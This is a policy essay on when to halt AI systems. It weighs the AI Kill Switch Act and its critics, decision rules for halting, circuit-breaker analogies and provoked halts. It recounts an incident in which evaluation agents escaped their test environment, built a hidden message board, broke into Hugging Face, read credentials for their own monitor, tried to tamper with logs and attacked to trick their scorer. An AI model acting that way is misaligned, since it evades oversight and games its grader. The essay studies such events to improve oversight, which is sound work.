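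Congress may also change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline in November that would preserve state laws that are more protective than federal law, and that no bill text had followed.

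### Criticism of the bill, and Lieu's defence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the law journal Lawfare in October 2026, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers' plans for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer on the first two points, since it names the Secretary of Homeland Security and lists the actions that an order may require. It is much less clear about when an order would be justified, because of the undefined operator, the ambiguous "or" and the missing standard of proof.

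CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, objects to the switch itself, arguing that a mandatory way to turn off AI systems would become another target for attackers. It compares the bill to a 1993 US government plan for an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The piece also says that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that the bill gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, through which the Secretary would act, too much discretion over what counts as a risk. The bill does let the Secretary redefine each year which companies and systems it covers, but gives no similar power to redefine a covered incident. Any discretion over what counts as an incident therefore comes from loose wording, which could also make political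 misuse easier.

Lieu's main defence of the bill, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), came out in August, two months before the Lawfare article. It argues that the June order against Anthropic showed what happens without a procedure, because officials had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. This is a good argument against having no law at all, since the government has already shown that it will improvise.

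It is a weaker answer to complaints about the bill's wording. Lieu describes the response as graduated, with restrictions first and a shutdown only if nothing milder would work. The bill partly supports this description by requiring an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but it doesn't require the Secretary to try or rule out milder measures first. Lieu also stresses that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had no malice, and asks what would happen if someone gave an AI model bad intent. If the operator did so, the Secretary might have to wait for a court to interpret the word "or".

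## How long attribution takes and what waiting costs

A halt trigger that depends on an incident's cause can't fire until someone has investigated that cause, and the AI keeps running in the meantime. The best-documented example of such a delay is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies have published enough dates for outsiders to follow the incident as a series of decisions to stop or continue.

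### From the first warning to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment without some of its usual safeguards.

The earliest warning that anyone noticed came in late May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's account mentions no halt at that point.

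On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Late on July 4, the agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June.

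Between July 11 and July 13, AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it still didn't know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no safeguards. In fact, the models belonged to a developer that was testing them.

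The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the research network at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

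OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs, and announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

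Responders therefore began stopping the evaluations before anyone found the link to Hugging Face. By 17:37 on July 19 they evidently knew that ExploitGym agents were involved, but they had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. (The introduction to OpenAI's technical report dates the first containment measures to July 20, but the detailed log in the same report has responders stopping runs on July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same order of events as the log.)

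The wider halt came later. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed earlier. OpenAI had stopped one evaluation on little evidence but waited for much more before withdrawing a whole family of models, roughly as a staged procedure would require.

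Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how its response looked. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) summarises one independent check, a Reuters account that employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of July 18–19.

### Which trigger would have fired

OpenAI had no published halt trigger for this kind of incident at the time. The table shows what each kind of trigger would probably have done, given what people knew on each date.

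| Date | Severity trigger | Behaviour trigger | Attribution-dependent trigger | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | No | Yes, because of the internet access | Possibly | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| June 27 | No | Yes, if the rule covered unapproved communication or movement through the network | Doubtful, since the test told agents to hack | Let the run continue |
| July 5 | No, unless an internal outage counted | Yes | Possibly, once responders tied the damage to agents | Rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations two days later |
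| July 11–13 | Only at Hugging Face, and only with a low threshold | Yes at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had no alert | No | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| July 19 | No known harm outside OpenAI | Yes | Possibly, after some hours | OpenAI stopped the runs |
| July 20 | Only with a low threshold | Yes | Yes | OpenAI blocked the test, then shut down the models |

June 27 is the most instructive date because the responders correctly identified the system that was acting as one of their own. This seems to have reassured them. Signs of an unknown intruder searching the network would have been an emergency, but the same signs from a hacking test could look like the test working as intended. Faster attribution would not have helped, because the on-call staff already knew the source when they advised against stopping.

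A severity trigger would not have fired either, since nobody had yet suffered measurable harm. One set at ten deaths or $100 million, like the trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not have fired at any point in the incident. But a rule to halt any evaluation whose agents communicated or moved outside their assigned environment would have applied on June 27, regardless of who owned the agents or what the agents were trying to do.

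Even OpenAI's later thirty-minute rule might not have solved the problem, because staff who thought "it's only our evaluation" might have called the alert a false positive.

It is less clear that stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluations were interrupted in early July, and rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8. Halting one run for a day or two might have achieved no more than that interruption did. Preventing the attack would probably have meant keeping the evaluations off until someone understood what the agents had been doing, as a restart condition would require.

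OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. At the time, these monitors did not cover the evaluations involved. If such an alert had served as a behaviour trigger and responders had paused the runs within an hour, the runs would have stopped about a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI also used hindsight from the investigation to improve how well its monitors detect this sort of behaviour, so the incident is not an independent test of them. People can also receive an alert in time and still decide to continue, as happened on June 27.

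A halt can also depend on what a model can do, before anyone settles what it did or why. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model with "critical" cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several experts who thought the models in the July incident had reached that level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed. In August it put a different model, Astra, in the critical category. A capability threshold needs no attribution, but it is designed to govern months of development, and experts can argue for weeks about whether a model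 has reached it, so it would be little use to a duty officer who has to decide quickly.

### How long each answer took

On June 27 and July 19, OpenAI found out within hours which system was acting. After the July 19 alert, it took about a day to link its agents to the compromise at Hugging Face. By then, nine days had passed since the first compromise there.

Working out why the agents did it took far longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

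The fullest explanations came out on August 26, 38 days after the alert, and did not quite match. OpenAI's technical report described agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, which examined about 1,300 transcripts, found that the agents already knew how to produce answers. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer, in case the scorer rejected it. A trigger that required agreement on the agents' purpose might not have been met all summer.

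In some ways this was an easy case, because OpenAI owned the agents and had records of their actions and reasoning. The agents tried to tamper with their own records, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The engineers in the hospital case would not know at first which companies to ask for records.

But the incident is weaker evidence of slow attribution than it might seem, because from July 11 to July 19 OpenAI didn't know it had anything to investigate. Better detection would have shortened that delay more than better forensics would. Hugging Face knew it had a culprit to look for and still hadn't identified it on July 16, but it had been able to protect its servers anyway. It could not stop the agents, which turned back to OpenAI's own network after July 13 and continued there until July 19.

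### A rule for deciding whether to wait

Whether a wait of an hour, a day or a month is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose the people in charge can either halt a system now or let it run until investigators know whether a halt would help. Four quantities and one probability then matter:

- p, the probability that a halt would stop the harm
- T, the number of hours that attribution takes
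- H(T), the harm that occurs in those hours if nobody halts the system
- c, the cost of a halt per hour, such as lost service
- R, the fixed cost of stopping the system and starting it again.

Assume for now that a halt either stops all the harm immediately or does nothing, and that investigators know which after T hours. If a halt helps, people then halt the system or keep it halted. Otherwise, they let it run.

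If they halt now, they pay c × T for the lost hours and R for stopping and restarting, whether or not the halt helps. If they wait, the result depends on the truth. When a halt would have been useless, waiting costs them nothing extra, because the harm would have happened under either choice. When a halt would have helped, they suffer harm of H(T) and then have to pay R anyway, because they halt the system at the end. The average cost of waiting is therefore p × (H(T) + R), and they should halt now if

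p × (H(T) + R) > c × T + R.

Dividing both sides by H(T) + R gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt:

p > (c × T + R) ÷ (H(T) + R).

For example, using invented figures, suppose a halt costs $2 million an hour, plus $10 million to stop and restart, and the incident does $20 million of harm an hour. If attribution takes one hour, the threshold is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. If it takes 24 hours, the threshold is 58 ÷ 490, or about 12%.

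Harm may also accelerate, for example if agents spread from one hospital to the next. If it starts at $20 million an hour and grows continuously at 10% an hour, the total after T hours is 200 × (e^(0.1T) − 1) million dollars. The first day's harm is then about $2 billion, compared with $480 million at the steady rate, and the threshold falls to about 3%.

| Hours until attribution | Threshold for p if harm is steady | Threshold for p if harm grows 10% an hour |
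|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 39% |
| 6 | 17% | 13% |
| 24 | 12% | 3% |
| 48 | 11% | 0.4% |

If harm continues at a steady rate, the probability threshold for halting never falls below 10%, which is the hourly cost of the halt divided by the hourly harm. So a long investigation doesn't justify halting whenever there is a slight suspicion. If a halt costs more per hour than the harm it might prevent, it isn't justified at any probability.

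The last figure in the table warrants some scepticism because it assumes that harm keeps growing at the same rate. After two days, the incident would be doing $2.4 billion of harm an hour, and most incidents would run out of new targets, such as hospitals, before reaching that level. A responder who assumes that harm will keep growing can justify a halt on almost no evidence, so the assumption deserves as much scrutiny as p does.

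### The value of waiting for information

Waiting can also spare people a needless halt. Suppose p is 20% in the steady case. A one-hour wait has an 80% chance of saving the $12 million cost of a needless halt and a 20% chance of losing $18 million, which is an hour of harm minus the $2 million that an hour's halt would have cost. On average, it saves $6 million. A 24-hour wait has an 80% chance of saving $58 million and a 20% chance of losing $432 million, so on average it loses $40 million. With the same evidence, responders should therefore wait if they expect an answer within an hour and halt if they expect it to take a day.

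Usually they don't know how long attribution will take. Suppose there is an even chance that checking the logs identifies the cause in an hour, and that otherwise it takes a day. With p still at 20%, the average cost is $35 million for halting immediately, $52 million for waiting for the answer however long it takes, and $33 million for waiting an hour and then halting if there is no answer. The difference between the best two options is small, and different numbers could reverse it, but a short deadline, such as OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, protects people from the worst policy, which is to keep waiting because the answer always seems close.

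Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If engineers in the hospital case would stop the agents whether a gang or a misdirected agent was behind the commands, they don't need to find out which before halting them. A short wait would be worthwhile to learn whether the agents or a faulty database update caused the damage.

### What p measures

The probability in the rule is the probability that a halt would help. It is easy to confuse with the probability that an AI acted on its own, and confusing the two can reverse the decision.

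Suppose that at nine o'clock in the hospital case, engineers think there is a 35% chance that a gang is working through the agents, a 15% chance that the agents are acting on their own, and a 50% chance that the cause lies elsewhere. If halting the agents would end the harm in either of the first two cases, p is 50%. That is above the 40% threshold for a one-hour wait, so the engineers should halt the agents at once. An official who used only the 15% figure would wait, ignoring the more likely case in which a halt could save somebody, that a gang is using the agents.

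The two probabilities can also differ in the other direction. If an agent is known to have acted on its own but has already copied itself somewhere the halt can't reach, attribution is complete but p is low.

Knowing who is responsible can still affect p indirectly. A gang with a second model ready might continue after a halt, whereas a confused maintenance agent would not. But learning the gang's name or motive would help the responders only to the extent that it helped them find out about the second model.

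An estimate of p should also refer to the halt that people will actually carry out. On July 5, OpenAI might have given a high probability that shutting down the compromised service would stop the agents' activity, and the shutdown did stop it for about two days. The chance that a shutdown followed by a restart on July 7 would prevent later harm was evidently much lower.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

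The rule treats a dollar of harm and a dollar of halt costs as equal, but different people usually pay them. In July the harm fell partly on Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have paid for any delay to its evaluations. Suppose a developer counts only a tenth of the harm, because strangers suffer the rest. In the steady example with a 24-hour investigation, its threshold rises from 12% to 58 ÷ 58, or 100%. It would refuse to halt unless it was certain, and its arithmetic would be correct from its own point of view. This is a reason to give somebody outside the company a say, or to fix the trigger before anyone knows who will bear the harm. (Somebody also has to put deaths and lost revenue on the same scale, which the rule doesn't help with.)

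The costs of a halt are hard to estimate, even for the company that pays them. Forlini reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The cost of that pause probably overstates R. If a halt is justified, the restart will be expensive whether the company halts now or after the investigation, so that expense doesn't affect the choice of when to halt. R should therefore include only the cost of restarting after a halt that turns out to be needless, and two weeks of repairs after a real break-in are a poor guide to that. R should also exclude the millions of dollars in computing that the investigation probably cost, since a company has to investigate whether or not it halts first.

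Widening a halt's scope raises both c and R. If stopping and restarting costs $100 million instead of $10 million and harm is steady, the threshold rises from 12% to about 26% for a day's investigation and from 40% to 85% for an hour's. A wider halt therefore needs a stronger justification, as in the staged procedure, unless it is also much more likely to work.

Delay can do damage that H(T) leaves out, because the rule assumes that a halt will work as well after T hours as it would now. If an agent is copying itself or collecting passwords, some of the harm comes later, and a later halt may not prevent it. In a small example of this, OpenAI's agents read secrets on July 19 that included credentials for the tool meant to detect those agents. When waiting might leave people unable to halt at all, they should act on a lower probability than the rule gives.

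A halt can also change how long attribution takes. It may speed it up by preserving evidence and freeing staff to investigate, or slow it down because investigators can no longer watch what the agents do next. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face the day after it began stopping the runs, partly from files it had preserved. The halt didn't prevent a quick answer in that case, though this doesn't prove that it sped up attribution.

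Finally, the investigators may be wrong. This matters less for the choice between halting and waiting than for what happens next, because people who halted at once would restart based on the same wrong answer. On June 27, OpenAI's responders soon knew the source, and there is no sign that agents did serious harm while they looked for it, so there is no reason under the rule to criticise them for investigating first. Their decision went wrong after attribution, when they had to judge what the agents might do if the run continued. They apparently expected very little harm, and with that estimate almost any calculation would have favoured continuing. Under a behaviour trigger, agents outside their assigned environment would already have counted as dangerous, and no one on call would have had to imagine what they might do.

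## Mistaken halts and deliberately provoked ones

The rule for when to wait covers one incident at a time, but someone writing a trigger has to consider a year of alerts, most of which may be harmless.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large AI company gets 10,000 serious alerts a year and that a halt would help in 10 of those cases. The company's trigger looks accurate because it catches 90% of those 10 cases and wrongly fires on only 1% of the other 9,990. But it produces about 100 needless halts a year and only 9 correct ones, so about eleven of every twelve halts are mistakes.

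Suppose that investigators check the cause before any halt. Their check passes 80% of the true cases that reach them and 5% of the false ones, which leaves about 7 correct halts and 5 needless ones. The company avoids 95 needless halts but misses about two more cases where a halt would have helped, in addition to the one the trigger missed.

The check therefore avoids about 53 needless halts for each extra case it misses. If it took no time, it would be worth having unless a missed case did more than 53 times the damage of a needless halt. But it does take time, and if the delay wastes half the benefit of the 7 remaining correct halts, the break-even figure falls to about 18.

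Pausing one research run for an hour does little harm, and an escape like the one in July could easily do more than 18 times as much, so a company should pause before it checks. Withdrawing a popular model for a month could do as much harm as the incident it was meant to prevent, so the company should wait for the check before doing that.

The answer also depends on how many of the alerts are real. The table compares the routine alerts above with 1,000 alerts that arrive while hospitals or power companies are already failing, assuming a halt would help in 100 of the 1,000.

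| | Routine alerts | Alerts in a visible emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases where a halt would help | 10 | 100 |
| Correct and needless halts without the check | 9 and 100 | 90 and 9 |
| Correct and needless halts with the check | 7 and 5 | 72 and fewer than 1 |
| Needless halts avoided per extra case missed | 53 | 0.5 |

In the emergency, attributing the cause before halting would make sense only if a needless halt did more than twice as much damage as a missed one. Four hospitals losing their records at once is already strong evidence that something is badly wrong, so the check would rule out few false alarms. Attribution is worth the delay mainly for routine alerts, when the proposed halt would be disruptive and the harm develops slowly.

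The results also depend on what the investigators check. So far they have checked whether a halt would help, mostly by finding out whether these agents are doing the damage. Suppose instead that they check whether an AI acted on its own, and that human attackers are behind half of the ten true cases. Even with the same error rates, this check would reject nearly all the attackers' cases, leaving about 4 correct halts instead of 7, and it would prevent no more needless halts.

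False alarms also wear people out. With the unchecked trigger, there is about a 42% chance that any ten consecutive halts will all be needless. After ten needless halts, staff may well ignore the next one or persuade a manager to switch the trigger off.

### What a needless halt costs

Anthropic argued that the US government had forced it into a needless halt in June. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without any safeguard being bypassed.

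If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing, because they could use another company's model, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in calling the halt needless, and officials had heard a more worrying account of what the bypass could extract. But Anthropic's test is sensible, because a halt will prevent little harm if attackers have an equally good substitute.

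The company also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models, since people can bypass any current safeguard in some narrow way. In the arithmetic above, that trigger would catch every dangerous model but also wrongly stop almost all the others.

Some of the people who lose access to a halted model are defending systems against attack. Anthropic said that defenders used the capability in question every day. There is no good public estimate of how much the 19 days harmed their work, but Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July, when it had to investigate an attack and the usual models wouldn't help.

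Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading models from commercial providers. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The analysis took hours, and the company estimates that it would usually have taken days.

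Nobody had ordered a halt, but for this task Hugging Face was restricted much as if someone had. The OpenAI agents that attacked it were not. A wide halt of commercial models could produce the same imbalance, because it would stop customers who follow the rules but not anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

The damage to Hugging Face was small because it had a model it could run itself. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own systems. A hospital would probably not have the hardware or staff to do the same. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident, which would be just as useful in a halt. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

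### Stock-market circuit breakers

For decades, stock exchanges have used trading halts that trigger regardless of cause. A market-wide circuit breaker suspends trading in all shares when a major index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. The table shows the three US thresholds, as listed by MarketBeat, beside the two that China used briefly in 2016.

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
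|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall, rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7% fall, rest of the day | None |

The US stock market's circuit breaker stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at the first threshold. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, the previous market-wide halt was on October 27, 1997. Regulators changed the thresholds in between, so this record is an imperfect guide to how often the current ones would stop trading. Still, halts on five days in more than 22 years are unlikely to cause fatigue.

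The March halts seem to have helped, or at least to have done little damage. The World Federation of Exchanges studied detailed trading data and found that, on average, share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Its members run the exchanges, so they have an interest in this finding. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market, and finds that they encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. However, prices swung more just after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

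The New York Stock Exchange reported that after the halts, the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the day on three of the four days. On March 16, it later fell almost twice as far. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, which quotes this report, cautions that it is hard to know what would have happened without the halts.

Publishing a threshold may make people rush to act before it is reached. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who fear being unable to sell their shares during a halt sell early, and their selling brings on the halt. The evidence from March 2020 conflicts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed large price falls that seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, though a worsening panic alone can have that effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt. Studies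 of other markets have also had mixed results, and most concern price limits on single shares because market-wide halts are rare.

China's circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, is the best-known case for the magnet effect. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On January 7, the same sequence closed the market within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

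The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second stops trading for only another 15 minutes. But two days in a falling market can't prove that the circuit breaker caused the rush to sell, and Chinese shares kept falling that month without it.

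Designers of AI triggers could copy the American spacing between thresholds, with a brief and narrow first halt and a much higher threshold for the next. Otherwise, customers expecting a long shutdown might rush to finish their work or move it all to another provider, which could then be overloaded. An attacker might also try to do as much damage as possible before reaching the threshold.

The comparison has limits. A market halt stops buyers and sellers alike, whereas an AI halt may stop the defenders and miss the attacker. Everybody also knew about the pandemic in March 2020, so those four days provide little evidence of how a halt works when people don't yet know the cause. Finally, deliberately pushing a whole stock index down by 7% takes an enormous amount of money, while setting off an AI trigger could cost far less.

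### Setting off a halt on purpose

Suppose a gang has locked the records in the hospital case and is demanding a ransom, but the maintenance agents are restoring the records faster than the gang can lock them. The gang would like the agents switched off. If a published rule halts all such agents after two deaths, the gang may not need to do anything more, because any deaths its attack causes count towards the threshold. If the rule depends on abnormal behaviour, the gang could try to make one agent misbehave, or appear to.

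Behaviour triggers are generally easier to provoke than triggers based on harm, because nobody has to be hurt. A competitor or a bored teenager who would never kill ten people might be willing to make an agent look as if it had crossed a boundary.

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act have concentrated on a related danger, that an attacker might take over the switch itself. The opinion piece in CyberScoop compares the switch to the Clipper Chip but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The chip's flaw put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a compromised AI switch would threaten the availability of services, including banks, power grids and water systems that come to rely on agents. An attacker who provoked a halt could cause the same loss without a break-in, because authorized officials would activate the switch.

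The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. The piece argues that a kill switch won't solve this problem and will create new dangers for infrastructure, and it recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. An AI that can lock out its controllers might also disable a switch. But the objection applies mainly to one switch on which a great deal depends, and is much less persuasive against suspending a single account, which providers can already do.

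Provoking a halt also becomes more tempting as the halt's scope widens. A false alarm that stops only the agents on one hospital's network gains the gang a little time at that hospital. If the halt instead stops the agents of every customer using the same model, one false alarm disables the defenders in all four cities and disrupts many unrelated businesses.

An attribution-dependent trigger would block some of these attempts, because investigators might discover that a person had made the agent misbehave. However, somebody who can plant false records can also plant evidence that an AI acted alone. Convincing evidence of that kind is harder to produce than a burst of strange commands, so requiring attribution makes the trick more difficult but still possible.

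Some provoked halts are also correct. If the gang has enough control over an agent to make it cross a security boundary, the hospital should probably stop that agent until someone has cleaned it up, even though the gang wanted that. Stopping anything else along with it is needless.

### Governments and vague triggers

If a trigger is worded loosely enough to cover whatever a government already wants to stop, the government doesn't have to provoke an incident to use it. Americans had this argument about the internet in 2010. Linux Today's *Senate ‘Internet Kill Switch’ Bill Moves Forward* reports that a Senate committee unanimously approved the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, despite concern that it would let the president switch off the internet.

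eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* explains that the bill would have let the president order critical computers, networks and websites to be disconnected from the internet. The bill did not use the words "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security would have kept the list of critical systems. One test for listing a system was whether its disruption could cause "severe economic consequences", a phrase that could cover a power grid or, if read broadly, a large news site.

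Early in 2011, the Egyptian government told internet providers to cut off access during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. According to International Business Times' *Congress*, members of the Senate committee then defended their bill by denying that it promoted a kill switch. Two of its sponsors, Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, later added language saying that the government would have no such authority. *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'* (Horbrook, 2011) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who welcomed the addition but didn't believe that the earlier text had created the power. The bill never became law.

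The sponsors and Microsoft may have been right about the original text, but clearer wording at the start might have spared the bill's supporters months of denying that it granted a power they said they had never wanted. Careful wording restrains officials who expect to answer to a court, but it does little to restrain governments like Egypt's, which simply gave the providers an order.

The same suspicion has returned with AI. *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents the House bill as one of several federal attempts to control the AI industry. It objects that the bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security "sweeping power" to shut systems down, seriously harming competition and security. It adds that a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as failing to maintain the means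 to shut a model down, before anybody has declared an emergency. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate kill-switch bill by Senator John Kennedy, citing the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*).

"Sweeping" is a fair description of what the Secretary could order, but less fair of when the Secretary could order it, since the House bill requires one of four kinds of incident. Lieu adds that the Secretary would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department. That might slow down a rash official, although all three serve the same president.

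The June order shows why people worry about motives. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) recounts that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also reportedly resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. This doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, and officials had heard about a real bypass. But when an order states no grounds, outsiders can't tell whether it was motivated by security or a grudge.

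Restarting can be misused too. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it would give federal authorities early access to its most advanced models for testing and assign research teams to government priorities. These measures may well be sensible, but nobody had published the conditions for lifting the halt, so outsiders can't tell which promises addressed the original concern and which were concessions made to resume business. Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could also have threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to cooperate.

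Public fear can push an official in the same direction. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten American adults said there was at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. An official might therefore be praised for halting a model on weak evidence.

### Blurring the evidence

Attackers can block an attribution-dependent trigger by keeping investigators from agreeing on what caused the harm, even if the harm itself is obvious.

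This kind of confusion can arise even when nobody is targeting a halt trigger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived computing environments and moved their control system between public services. Investigators had to separate the agents' decoy activity from the real damage, and even after that, the company couldn't identify the model. Under a rule that required proof that an AI was acting outside human direction, that uncertainty would have protected the agents from a halt.

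If a halt required attributing the incident to the AI itself, a human attacker could keep the AI running simply by leaving evidence that a human was directing it. That evidence would be true, whereas a hostile AI would have to fabricate it.

Who must prove an incident's cause matters as much as what triggers a halt. If officials must prove the cause before halting a system, uncertainty delays the halt and helps the attacker. If the operator must instead explain the cause before restarting, uncertainty keeps the system off, so someone who wants the service disabled can provoke a halt and obscure the evidence to prolong it. This is another reason to let reviewers accept safeguards that work under several possible explanations, rather than require a complete explanation before restart.

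### Making triggers harder to exploit

A trigger is harder to fool if it requires evidence from separate sources. In the hospital case, these could include the hospitals' own count of diverted ambulances and the network's record of the agents' commands. Hugging Face detected its intrusion in roughly this way, when an AI-assisted system correlated security signals that might have meant little individually.

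Requiring every source to agree makes false alarms rare, but it also lets an attacker prevent a halt by silencing one source. Many reactor protection systems avoid this by acting when, for example, two out of three sensors agree. Suppose the company with 10,000 alerts had three independent signals, each as accurate as its original trigger, and halted whenever two of them fired. It would catch 9.7 of the 10 true cases on average, with about 3 needless halts. Both figures are better than those for the check on cause, and the company would not have to establish anyone's intent.

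Those figures depend heavily on the signals being independent. Three monitors that all read the same log effectively provide only one signal. If an attacker can make one of the three signals fire all the time, an error in either of the others is enough to cause a halt, and needless halts rise to about 200 a year. If the attacker instead stops one from firing, the company catches 8 of the 10 cases.

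A narrow halt does less harm if it is mistaken and gives an attacker less to gain from provoking it. But narrow halts require preparation, as Anthropic found in June when it couldn't tell foreign users from the rest. A provider needs records that identify an abusive account before it can suspend only that account. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, partly to investigate bypasses, and admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. People who worry about governments misusing a halt may also object to a provider storing conversations for a month.

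During a wide halt, it might be better to put agents in hospitals and other essential services into a restricted mode than to stop them. Exempting these users altogether would give an attacker a reason to work through their accounts.

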